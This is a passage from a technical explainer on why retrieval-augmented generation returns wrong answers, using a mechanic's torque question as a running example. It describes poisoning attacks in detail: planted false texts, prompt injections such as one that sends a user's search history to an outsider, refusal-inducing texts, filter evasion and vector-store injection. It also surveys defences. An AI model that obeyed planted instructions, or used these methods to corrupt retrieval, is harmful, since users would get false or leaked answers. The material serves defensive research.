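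Simulations can exaggerate the problem for systems that use cosine similarity. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports skewness of −0.10, 2.32 and 11.62 for random vectors at three dimensionalities, but only 0.05, 0.27 and 0.37 after scaling the vectors to unit length, which has the same effect as using cosine similarity. Real text embeddings are less evenly spread, though. According to research that *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reviews, they tend to crowd into a narrow cone. A chunk near the middle of that cone is fairly close to everything.

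The most extreme figure for text comes from *HypRAG* (2026), which used 100,000 web passages and 6,980 questions. With one experimental embedding method, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in the top ten results for any question. At least 30% would have been absent with any method, because 6,980 top-ten lists have only 69,800 places. But with this method, the lists contained only about 2,550 different passages.

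A growing collection can bury the right chunk even without hubs. S and colleagues found that the scores of irrelevant documents for a given query roughly follow a bell curve. They measure the separation as

G = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, and σ₋ is the standard deviation of the irrelevant scores. If G is 4, an irrelevant document has about a 0.003% chance of outscoring a typical relevant one. Among 1,000 documents that will rarely happen, but among a million, about 32 will do so, and the right chunk will drop out of the top ten. When S and colleagues added a million web passages to a collection of scientific abstracts, the share of relevant documents in the top ten fell by roughly 20%.

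### Similar but not relevant

The search ranks chunks by similarity, which is only a stand-in for relevance. A simplified embedding that S and colleagues use in one of their proofs helps to show where the two diverge. It gives each word a vector at nearly right angles to all the others, adds up the vectors of the words in a text, and scales the sum to unit length. The cosine similarity between a question of q different words and a chunk of m different words, with i words in common, is then approximately

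i / √(qm)

Suppose the mechanic's question has six words that matter. The right page has 100 different words, including all six, and scores 6/√600 = 0.24. A ten-word note, "For the torque of lubricated bolts, see the next chapter", might share four of the six and score 4/√60 = 0.52. The note ranks first because it is short and repeats her words, but it doesn't give the torque value she needs.

Negation barely changes a page's score. Adding "not" to the 100-word page reverses an instruction but lowers the page's score only from 0.245 to 0.244. Changing a number or date may have no effect. If the manufacturer raises the torque from 45 to 50 Nm and both editions of the page are in the store, they get the same score because the question contains neither number, and it is a matter of chance which edition ranks first.

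Trained embedding models account for word order and context, so they can do better than this formula, but they still confuse related things. In one such model, S and colleagues measured an angle of 33° between "black tea" and "iced tea" and 62° between "feta cheese" and "wrestling". A search for people who like one tea can therefore return people who like the other. Training on LIMIT widened the angle between the teas to 47° but narrowed the angle between cheese and wrestling to 45°.

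Better embeddings will not identify the current edition of a page, since the old and new editions may be equally relevant to the question. The system needs information from outside the text, such as a revision date stored with each chunk, so it can exclude superseded editions before ranking the rest.

### Keyword search, several vectors and reranking

Keyword search avoids some of these errors because it matches words directly. BM25, the standard method, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. BM25 came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But its score fell by more than 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the attributes in the small version's profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The same change lowered the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, by 38.9%.

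Since the two methods fail on different questions, many systems use hybrid search, which runs both and merges the results. One common rule gives each chunk 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. If the mechanic includes the bolt's part number, the right page might rank first by keywords and eighth by embeddings, scoring 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311 points. The similar bolt's page might rank first by embeddings and twelfth by keywords, scoring 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303, so the right page ranks higher in the merged list. Hybrid search helps less with negation or old editions, where the competing pages share nearly all their words. Weller and colleagues did not test hybrids on LIMIT.

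Multi-vector search keeps a separate vector for each token. It finds the best match in the document for each token of the question and adds up those scores:

score(Q, P) = Σ over q in Q of max over p in P of (q · p)

A part number thus keeps its own vector, whereas a single-vector model, as Hugging Face's *Multi-Vector (Late Interaction) Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* puts it, has to average it in with everything else. S and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their figures are the share of relevant documents that each model retrieved:

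| | One vector per text | One vector per token |
|---|---|---|
| LIMIT, top 10 | 1.2% | 39.5% |
| LIMIT with distinct one-token attributes, top 10 | 3.1% | 98.2% |
| LIMIT after training on it, top 10 | 39.7% | at least 98% |
| Ordinary web questions, top 100, before training on LIMIT | 63.1% | 83.0% |
| The same web questions after training on LIMIT | 38.1% | 82.0% |

Training the single-vector model for one task made it worse at another. The multi-vector model's performance hardly dropped, but its index is larger. It stores 128 numbers per token, so a 100-token chunk takes 12,800 numbers, compared with 1,024 for the single-vector model.

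*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that the advantage of multi-vector over single-vector models does not come only from training. The proof concerns queries that combine m conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, such as "red or blue, and wool or cotton". For some collections, the length of a single vector must grow exponentially with m, while the size of a multi-vector representation grows only as m⁶. The proof uses documents with over 770 million yes-or-no attributes each, even when m is 2, so it is weak evidence about ordinary manuals. In a more realistic shopping test on 50,000 product descriptions, multi-vector models did 2 to 10 times as well as single-vector models before training and about twice as well after it. The gap remained when the same network produced both kinds of embedding.

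A reranker can also correct the order, and Gemini's perfect score on the 46 profiles shows how much this can help. But a reranker can only reorder what the first search returns. On the full LIMIT dataset, the single-vector models' top 100 results contained less than 20% of the correct profiles, so reranking could not recover the others.

### A well-supported answer from the wrong page

If all of this fails, the model receives a page that looks right. It may decline to answer, but the abstention tests described earlier show that models often answer without the text they need. If the page gives a torque of 30 Nm for a similar bolt and the model answers 30 Nm, the answer passes a faithfulness check because the cited page contains that figure. Only a check that also compares the page with the question can reveal that the page is about a different bolt, and this will be hard if the chunk begins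 after the bolt's name.

The superseded edition is harder to catch because it names the right bolt. The correct torque for the lubricated bolt is now 50 × 0.9 = 45 Nm, but the old page leads the model to answer 40.5 Nm. That answer is faithful to the old page, which also counts as sufficient context. If the search returns both editions, the contradiction exposes the problem, and the model can choose between them if each page is dated. With k = 1, the mechanic sees one torque with a genuine citation and can't tell from the answer that a newer page exists.

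## False text planted in the document collection

An attacker may be able to give the mechanic a wrong torque without touching the vector store, by adding a page to the collection that the search finds and the model relies on. The embedding model processes a planted page like any other, so the page's vector matches its text. A check that compares vectors with their text will therefore miss the planted page, though it might catch vectors that were altered while their text was left unchanged.

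Planting false text can be easy because many systems search material that their operators do not control. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a website, and an employee can add to a company's internal documents. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's pages, and the attack it describes needs only a few short texts.

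### Being found and being believed

Zou and colleagues were the first to study this attack systematically. The attacker chooses a target question Q and a false target answer R, then writes a text P that has to meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval condition:** P is among the k texts that the search returns for Q.
- **Generation condition:** the model answers R when P is the only text in its prompt.

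In practice, the prompt will usually contain genuine passages as well as P, but a text that leads the model to give the false answer when it is the only passage is more likely to do so when there are others.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will rank first but contains no answer, and a persuasive false passage may rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore build P from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means joining the texts end to end. A language model writes I, the false passage, and the attacker tests whether it produces R. Getting a passage that worked took about two attempts on average. S is there to get the text retrieved. If the attacker knows nothing about the search system, S is the question itself, since no other text is more similar to it. An attacker who has the embedding model's parameters can instead adjust the wording of S to bring its vector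 closer to the question's.

They tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three standard sets: Natural Questions, which uses 2.7 million Wikipedia passages; HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts; and MS MARCO, which draws on web pages. They planted five texts per question, and the search returned five texts for each question. The attack success rate is the share of target questions for which the system's answer contains R. With GPT-4, it was 97%, 93% and 92% on the three sets. People who read the GPT-4 answers to Natural Questions put the rate at 92% instead of 97%.

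The planted text P combines the question with a false passage, and each part was also tested alone. On Natural Questions, texts that only repeated the question were always retrieved, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time. With only the false passage, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, because the search often missed the passage. On HotpotQA, the search found the false passage almost every time without the question, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

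These rates come from an extreme case. The attacker planted as many texts as the search returned, so about 96% of the text the model read on Natural Questions was the attacker's. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test does not show whether a model can reason about conflicting evidence. A person who found the same false claim in every source would probably believe it too.

### Facts, instructions and refusals

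A planted fact works because the model treats retrieved text as evidence. Attackers can also plant instructions for the model to follow, which is called prompt injection. This can do more damage than a wrong answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an instruction to send the user's search history to an outsider. In Zou and colleagues' tests, planted instructions to give the target answer succeeded on 62% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. This was a lower rate than for planted facts, partly because the search returned the instructions less often.

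A third kind of planted text is meant to make the system refuse to answer. A planted page might cause the model to respond that no reliable torque exists for the bolt, leaving the mechanic without an answer. The refusal contains no false torque for a fact-checker to catch, and an engineer may mistake it for a gap in the manual. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which compares 13 attacks and 7 defences, classes this separately as denial of service. Some of these attacks work only when a question contains a particular trigger.

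A defence against one kind of attack may not work against another. In that benchmark, one group of defences stopped refusal attacks effectively but gave limited protection against attempts to force a particular wrong answer. *RAGuard* (2026), a defence against planted facts, explicitly excludes planted instructions, triggers, and attacks that flood the collection with irrelevant passages. It also excludes the manipulation of opinions, where there is no single correct answer.

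### One planted text against newer models

Later attacks use a single text per question. CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest finding. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) goes further with a text that names the correct answer and gives a reason why earlier sources supposedly got it wrong. Leaving out this denial lowered the attack's success rate by 17 percentage points on average.

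Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five single-text attacks on eight models, using only questions that each system answered correctly without an attack. The search returned five passages. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of four of the attacks on Natural Questions.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 44 | 55 | 41 |
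| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 82 | 69 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 76 | 44 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 60 | 60 | 34 |

PoisonedRAG is much weaker with one planted text than with five. Newer models are not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all four attacks, possibly because a model trained to follow its prompt closely also follows a hostile passage closely.

Some of these rates may be too high, because the test counts an attack as successful whenever the answer mentions the false claim, even to reject it. Korn used a stricter rule, under which an attack fails if the answer also gives the correct information. Under that rule, CorruptRAG still succeeded on 81.9% of the Natural Questions items that GPT-5-mini otherwise answered correctly, even with ten passages in the prompt. That is close to the 83% that Zhurekbay and colleagues measured for the same model and attack, so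 the looser test does not explain the high rate in this case.

### Less alarming results

Korn also tried a plain false passage, similar to an ordinary error in a company's documents, written without trying to improve its ranking or discredit other sources. The search found it for only 61.5% of questions, and it succeeded on 32.8% of all questions.

The system's design also mattered. Korn ran GPT-5-mini in four designs, each with one planted text. The rates below cover questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which the planted text reached the model.

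| Design | CorruptRAG | Plain false passage |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agent that can search again | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| One model per passage, followed by a debate | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Model that writes code to examine about 2,600 passages | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The last design did best against CorruptRAG, but it also had far more honest text to weigh against the planted text, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of better reasoning. The debating models resisted the attack, but they gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even when nothing had been planted. Korn's version differs from the original design, however, and may understate how well the original performs.

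Preparing documents in the usual way can also weaken an attack. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, added chunking and a reranker to a simple test system, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. Chunk boundaries can separate the repeated question from the false answer, and rerankers rank passages higher when they make sense on their own. The chunks were at most 512 characters long, or about 85 English words. Larger chunks would split fewer planted texts, so many real systems would probably get less protection. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that slightly rephrasing the user's question could halve an attack's effectiveness.

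The results also depend on which model writes the false text. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4. In *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026) repeated the attack using small models to write the text and GPT-4o to answer the questions. The share of correct answers fell from 82% to between 50% and 74% on Natural Questions, and from 92% to between 24% and 42% on PopQA.

Attackers can adapt to reranking, chunking and rephrasing. Nie and colleagues optimised their texts for the reranker and for many possible chunk boundaries, and the success rate in the full system returned to about 90%. Optimising for the search alone achieved only 14% with GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues trained a model to write texts that survive chunking and rephrasing, and these texts were up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at planting false facts. The lower success rates therefore apply to attackers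 who have not prepared for a realistic system.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Xiang and colleagues mention two cases involving deployed products. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on indexed web pages. The false text reached the system the same way a planted fact would, but the researchers identify no attacker. In Microsoft Copilot, poor access control over retrieved material made it possible to hijack the assistant and run code. Neither case shows how often people plant text on purpose.

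An agent's memory is another route for false text, because it is a document collection that the agent itself adds to. The forged reasoning mentioned earlier was planted this way in an experiment. In another experiment, *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) supplied false technical knowledge to AI agents working on computer-security challenges. Agents built on Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini all adopted some of the false claims. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected several that the older Opus 4 had accepted, so better models can resist some planted claims. When an attack failed, the search had often retrieved the planted claim, but the model identified it as false.

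### Filters that inspect each passage

The simplest defence checks each retrieved passage and removes suspicious ones before they reach the model. A common signal is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It can catch strings of odd words, but false text written by a language model is as fluent as legitimate text. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) set a perplexity filter to remove about 1% of legitimate passages, and it missed all of PoisonedRAG's original texts for Natural Questions.

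Researchers have reported near-perfect detection with other filters, but Kumar and Sahaym show that this often depends on how the hostile texts were made. PoisonedRAG's texts begin with the target question, a clue that makes them easy to detect because honest passages seldom contain it. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least 8 used texts with this clue, and 5 others used texts that stood out by their length or repetition. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's texts and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of them, but the share that the best published content filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

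A filter can also fail because its threshold is wrong. Kumar and Sahaym built a filter that gives each passage a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. They padded hostile medical texts with meaningless filler to the length of ordinary documents. The filter still scored a hostile text higher than an honest one 95.3% of the time, but it missed 98.6% of the hostile texts because their scores now fell below the threshold. Lowering the threshold so that the filter blocked 5% of honest passages reduced the misses to 32.1%. However, an attacker who knew about the filter and adapted to it got 97.7% of hostile texts past it.

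Defences can also mistake honest passages for planted ones, and 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report these false alarms. If a filter removes the page the mechanic needs, the effect is the same as a failed search. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the first stage of TrustRAG, a defence that removes clusters of suspiciously similar passages, also removed 24.4% of honest ones.

### Checking passages against other knowledge

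Some defences look for contradictions instead. If nine pages give a torque of 45 Nm and one gives 85 Nm, they treat the last as suspect. But genuine sources also disagree, and a contradiction filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested removed 42.0% of genuine passages. If the manufacturer has just raised the torque to 50 Nm, the one correct page will contradict all the old copies. The CorruptRAG attack exploits this by presenting its false answer as an update.

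AstuteRAG has the model compare the retrieved passages with what it learned in training. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that this cut the success rate of planted instructions against GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions from 92% to 9%. On Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, DenialRAG still succeeded on 75–86% of questions across the three sets. The defence relies on the model already knowing the answer, which is likely when a large model is asked something that Wikipedia covers. It would help much less with a torque value that appears only in a company's private manual.

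Telling the model to be careful also has mixed effects. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, a defence that adds sceptical instructions reduced the planted instruction's success on GPT-5.2 from 92% to 16%. But in *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tried a simpler warning about unreliable evidence on Llama 3 8B, and the share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA.

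Dahal and Xiong compared the result for each question with and without a defence, which reveals errors that an overall success rate hides. With one hostile passage among five, a simple count of matching words showed no net benefit from TrustRAG, which appeared to remove the false answer from 20 of 100 HotpotQA responses and introduce it in 20 others. When the researchers read those 40 pairs of responses, they found that 16 of the removals were real, but only 6 of the introductions were. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false claim while doubting or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore helped overall, though it also misled the model on a few questions that it would otherwise have got right.

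How well a defense works can depend heavily on the number of hostile passages. One detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the search scores, caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five passages was hostile but none when all five were, presumably because no passage stood out from the rest. TrustRAG did better on HotpotQA when there were more hostile passages. With five, which resemble one another, it reduced false answers from 96 to 32 by the word-matching count, but with one, the count stayed at 60.

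Refusals can make a defence look better than it is. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that most studies count a refusal as a failed attack, so a system that declined nearly every question would appear almost perfectly secure. None of the studies it reviewed reported how often the defended system refused.

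### Voting on isolated passages

Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG to limit how much influence each passage can have, rather than to identify the hostile ones. An ordinary system puts all ten passages into one prompt, where a single hostile passage can affect how the model treats the other nine. RobustRAG gives the model each passage separately and combines the ten answers.

For multiple-choice questions it can simply take a vote. Suppose the search returns k passages and the attacker has planted k′ of them. The planted passages push out the lowest-ranked honest ones, so k − k′ honest votes remain. Let a be the number of honest votes for the leading answer and b the number for the runner-up. The attacker's best move is to give all k′ votes to the runner-up, so the leader is certain to win if

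a > b + k′, or equivalently a − b > k′

If an attacker planted two of the ten passages, the other eight supply genuine votes. If six of those votes are for 40.5 Nm and two are for 45 Nm, the attacker can at most narrow the result to 6 to 4, and 40.5 Nm still wins. If the genuine votes split 5 to 3, the attacker can force a 5 to 5 tie, so 40.5 Nm is no longer guaranteed to win.

An attacker who edits existing pages has more power, because each edit can move a vote from the leader to the runner-up. Two edits can turn a 7–3 lead among the original ten votes into a 5–5 tie, but they only reduce an 8–2 lead to 6–4.

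This is called certified robustness because the result follows from counting and holds whatever the hostile passages contain. An attacker gains no extra votes by wording the passages better or knowing how the defence works. The guarantee covers only the outcome of the vote, so if most honest passages support a wrong answer, the defence protects that wrong answer.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "40.5 Nm" and "use 40.5 newton-metres" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts the answers containing each keyword, and discards the rare keywords. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. With the default settings for short answers and ten usable responses, a keyword must appear in at least min(0.2 × 10, 3) = 2 of them. A false torque is therefore discarded if it comes from one hostile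 passage but survives if it comes from two. A higher threshold would stop it but could also discard correct keywords.

Another version of RobustRAG works during generation. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token separately for each passage, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities. A probability cannot exceed 1, so k′ hostile passages can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most k′. As in the vote, the leading token is safe if its lead is larger than k′.

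### What the guarantee costs

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG mainly with one hostile passage in ten. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the keyword version answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. Under attack, it was guaranteed to answer 38% of the questions correctly. Its actual accuracy under attack may be higher, because it may also correctly answer questions for which there is no guarantee. On Natural Questions, the guarantee covered 26% of the questions.

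Long answers lose more quality under RobustRAG. On a task of writing short biographies, the average quality score without an attack fell from 78.4 out of 100 to 64.8 with the keyword version and 71.2 with one setting of the token version. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the undefended system, depending on the task and version.

In actual attacks, the keyword and token versions kept the success rate at or below 15% in all of Xiang and colleagues' tests. Zhurekbay and colleagues later found higher rates on some tasks. With GPT-5.2, their five attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 15–21% of the time on Natural Questions and 32–37% of the time on HotpotQA, where an answer may require facts from several passages. A model that sees one passage at a time cannot combine those facts. For example, if the manual gives the bolt's torque on one page and the rule for lubrication on another,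 the model cannot work out the answer of 40.5 Nm from either page alone.

The guarantee no longer holds when half the passages are hostile. If five of ten passages are hostile, even a unanimous vote from the other five can end in a 5–5 tie. With more hostile passages than that, the defence can favour the false answer. When Dahal and Xiong filled all five places with hostile passages, a version of RobustRAG's keyword method endorsed the false answer in 71% of the HotpotQA cases and 57% of the Natural Questions cases that their judge model could clearly classify.

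Defences without a guarantee also often fail against well-prepared attackers. Nie and colleagues tested four defences, including TrustRAG and AstuteRAG, against texts they had optimised for chunking and reranking. The attack still succeeded on 65–86% of questions, depending on the model, question set and defence.

Voting suits web search best, because many independent pages may answer the same question. A maintenance manual may have only one page on the mechanic's bolt. If the search returns that page, one planted page and eight irrelevant ones, the correct and false torque values get one vote each. Retrieving more passages will not break the tie unless another genuine page covers the same bolt. The system then needs evidence of where each page came from, such as a signature from the manufacturer.

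## Altered and injected vectors in the vector store

If the manufacturer signs the text of every page in the maintenance manual, the mechanic's system can reject forged pages. But the signatures do not cover the vectors that the search uses to find those pages. Someone who can write to the vector store can therefore influence which page reaches the model without changing any of the text.

An attacker can tamper with the vectors in two ways. The first is to alter the vector of an existing chunk, either to bring the wrong page closer to a question or to move the right page so far away that the search never returns it. As in the earlier example, proofreading will not reveal the change. The second is to inject a new vector with text of the attacker's choice attached. The manual is still correct, but the store now holds a record that did not come from it.

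Setting a vector directly gives an attacker more control than writing text. An attacker who has the embedding model can compute a question's vector and store it as the vector of the wrong page. The angle between the question's vector and the page's is then zero, so the page ranks first whatever it contains. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, tried to find text whose embedding matched a chosen vector. Their best attempts were gibberish and averaged a cosine similarity of 0.864 to the target, an angle of about 30 degrees.

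### Who can write to the store

A database administrator can change vectors without breaking in, and an outsider with stolen credentials can make the same changes. The ingestion job, which splits documents, embeds the chunks and saves the results, also needs write permission. An attacker who takes over this job can swap vectors before they reach the store, and the database will record the change as a routine update.

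An attacker can get altered vectors into a victim's vector store without access to the victim's systems by uploading an altered copy of a public dataset. Li and colleagues point out in their study of vector databases that platforms such as Hugging Face offer datasets on finance, medicine and other subjects with ready-made embeddings. Users often load these embeddings without recomputing them, so any altered vectors enter their stores unchanged.

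An attacker who can only read the store cannot change which chunks the search returns. They may be able to reconstruct much of the original text from the vectors, an attack called embedding inversion. This breaches confidentiality but does not by itself cause wrong answers. The stolen vectors can, however, help an attacker decide where to place new ones.

### Exposed and vulnerable databases

Every major vector database supports authentication, according to the security company Orca Security, but operators have to enable it, and some do not. UpGuard, another security company, surveyed 406 Chroma databases that were open to the internet without authentication. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes uranium mining documents that anyone could search. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints,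 only 2% of which required a login at the web level. That count covers AI services in general and has no separate figure for vector stores.

Authentication protects a vector store only if the software enforces it. According to OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Milvus accepted requests on a network port meant for monitoring without checking credentials, even when the operator had enabled authentication on the main ports. Anyone who could reach that port could insert and delete data. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed it in February 2026.

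A client that creates a collection in ChromaDB can specify which embedding model to use. As Tonglet (2026) explains in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, ChromaDB's Python server downloaded and loaded that model before checking whether the client had logged in. Models can include program code, so an attacker could run code on the server and reach all the data stored there. Of the internet-exposed ChromaDB instances that Tonglet found, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later, the versions with the vulnerable feature. Some of these may have been running ChromaDB's Rust server, which the flaw did not affect.

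Tonglet recommended switching to the Rust server, but a month later both servers turned out to have another flaw. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) reports that any logged-in user who knew a collection's identifier could read or change the collection, even if it belonged to another customer on the same server. HiddenLayer also reports, in *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026), that ChromaDB's built-in permission system checked whether a user was allowed to write but not whose data the permission covered.

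Attackers have also gained administrative access to the cloud systems that the vendor Qdrant uses to serve customers' databases, according to Antipov (2026) in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, a Russian-language news report of 6 December. Such access could make tampering possible, but it is not evidence that anyone changed a vector. The real-world incidents that Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) list in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* involved planted documents instead. In one, a security company showed that a single crafted document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot repeat false facts.

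### Why a vector at the centre attracts questions

An attacker who does not know what users will ask needs vectors that rank highly for many questions. Some chunks have such vectors naturally, because they lie near the centre of the stored vectors. Li and colleagues place vectors there deliberately, in what they call the Black-Hole Attack.

Almost none of the stored vectors lie near the centre, which is their average. If each vector consists of 50 independent random numbers with variance 1, for example, a vector near the centre would have to be close to average in nearly all 50 at once, which hardly ever happens. But a vector placed at the centre, like a natural hub, is usually closer to any given stored vector than that vector's neighbours are.

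By chance, about one stored vector in 2,300 will still be closer than the centre. In a store of 100,000 that makes more than 40 competitors, enough to push the injected vector out of the top ten. In a cluster of 100 similar vectors there will probably be none. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for normally distributed vectors. Roughly, the centre beats every stored vector for a typical point, except with probability δ, if

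d_eff ≳ log(n/δ)

where n is the number of stored vectors, ≳ means "at least about a constant times", and d_eff, the effective dimension, measures how many directions the vectors vary in substantially. A second condition limits how much of the variation can lie in a single direction. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, the required dimension grows slowly with the size of the store.

Real embeddings are not normally distributed, so the researchers also tested passages from HotpotQA, one of the question sets used in the planted-text experiments. They divided the vectors into clusters of about 100 and computed each cluster's centre. In stores of 100 to 100,000 vectors, a centre was the nearest neighbour by cosine distance for more than 74% of the vectors. The pattern was similar for questions that were not in the store.

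The attack grouped the stored vectors into more than 3,000 clusters, computed the centre of each, and inserted vectors a tiny random distance from each centre. An attacker can then attach any text to the inserted vectors.

### How much of the search the attack captures

The injected vectors made up about 1% of the store. When they were all placed around one overall centre, they made up roughly 30% of the top ten results. With one centre per cluster, Li and colleagues put the share at roughly 80%, but their detailed results reach that level only on HotpotQA. With exact search, the share was 68–77% on HotpotQA, 47–58% on Natural Questions and 30–55% on MS MARCO, depending on the embedding model.

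The study's highest headline figure, 94.4% of queries affected by the attack, also comes from HotpotQA. A query counts as affected if at least one of its ten results is an injected vector. On MS MARCO, the lowest figure was 46.2%.

MS MARCO has about 9 million passages, so an attacker injecting 1% would have to insert about 90,000 records, which an operator might well notice. At 0.1%, or about 9,000 records, the injected share of the top ten on MS MARCO fell from 55% to 15%. PoisonedRAG needed only five texts, but they worked for a single question. A 1% injection is less conspicuous in a small store, since it amounts to 20 vectors if the maintenance manual has 2,000 chunks.

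Li and colleagues defined four levels of access. The attacker can export every stored vector at the first level and only some at the second. At the third, the attacker cannot see the store but has the same embedding model and uses it to embed questions from public datasets. The attacker then places the injected vectors at the centres of clusters of these questions instead of clusters of documents. The table shows the share of the top ten results that were injected vectors when the embedding model was Contriever.

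| What the attacker knows | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stored vectors | 77% | 53% | 55% |
| One tenth of them | 62% | 26% | 19% |
| The embedding model and public questions | 93% | 81% | 39% |

The third attacker knows less about the store but does better on two of the three datasets. Questions tend to resemble one another in form, so their vectors gather in a region somewhat apart from the documents, which the attacker can locate using public questions. On ten of 14 datasets, this attacker's injected vectors took more than 30% of the top-ten places. On the other four, questions and documents lay so close together that the injected vectors had little advantage.

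At the fourth level, the attacker needs neither the store nor the embedding model and only alters a public dataset of ready-made embeddings. On three such datasets, the injected vectors filled 71–76% of the top-ten places. Attackers at the other three levels still need a way to write their vectors to the store, even when they know where to put them.

### Effect on answers

Li and colleagues attacked the vector store behind LongRAG, an existing question-answering system, to see how its answers changed. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

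| Question set | F1 before the attack | F1 after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.8 | 37.0 |
| 2WikiMQA | 44.5 | 33.3 |
| MuSiQue | 23.2 | 7.5 |

The loss is substantial, but smaller than one might expect from the 94.4% figure. A question can count as affected and still get a correct answer, because some genuine passages may remain or the model may already know the fact. F1 doesn't measure how often the model repeated the attacker's text rather than refusing or making its own error. Giving the reranker more passages to choose from did not stop the attack, which still succeeded more than 80% of the time at the largest number tested.

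### Correcting the geometry

One defence transforms the vectors to reduce hubness, so that central vectors lose their advantage. Li and colleagues tested three such corrections with Contriever. In the table, recall is the share of correct results that the search still found. The ranges cover the same three datasets.

| Correction | Injected share of the top ten | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
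| Centred L2 normalisation | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |

The first correction keeps the search accurate but barely hinders the attack. The second, which subtracts the average from each vector and rescales the result to unit length, removes most of the injected results but also loses roughly 25% to 40% of the correct ones. noHub makes the search practically useless. An operator who adopted the second correction would accept many more ordinary search errors every day to protect against an attack that may never happen.

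### Looking for suspicious vectors

Scanning for vectors that appear too often in search results does less damage to the search. Li and colleagues took a small sample of stored vectors from each cluster, searched the store with each one, and counted how often every vector appeared in the results. They removed any vector whose count was more than twice the median for vectors that appeared at least once. Against an attacker who had exported the whole store, this cut the injected share from 77% to 7% on HotpotQA and to less than 2% on the other two datasets. Recall remained around 95%.

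Against the attacker who used public questions, the share fell only from 93% to 92% on HotpotQA, and from 81% to 68% on Natural Questions. The scan searched with document vectors, but the injected vectors lay near questions, so few searches found them. SeCon-RAG, a filter that flags vectors close to cluster centres, had the same weakness on HotpotQA. With 10,000 clusters, it caught 98.3% of the first attacker's injected vectors but 13.5% of the second's.

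Searching with sample questions might close this gap. Pathak and Sharma do so before a new record enters the store. Their score for a record d is

h(d) = (number of sample questions for which d would enter the top k) / (number of sample questions)

and they quarantine records that score too high. With 5,571 sample questions and k = 10, the limit worked out at about four questions. This caught every injected vector designed to attract questions on all subjects. It also stopped about 1% of ordinary documents and 86% of natural hubs, which a person would then have to review.

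However, Pathak and Sharma did not test attacks that spread their effect over many records, as the Black-Hole Attack does. If 5,571 questions were spread evenly over 3,000 clusters, a vector at one cluster's centre would attract about two of them, which is below the limit. Their check also covers only records that arrive through the ingestion job, so someone with stolen database credentials can bypass it. It does not cover existing vectors that an attacker changes.

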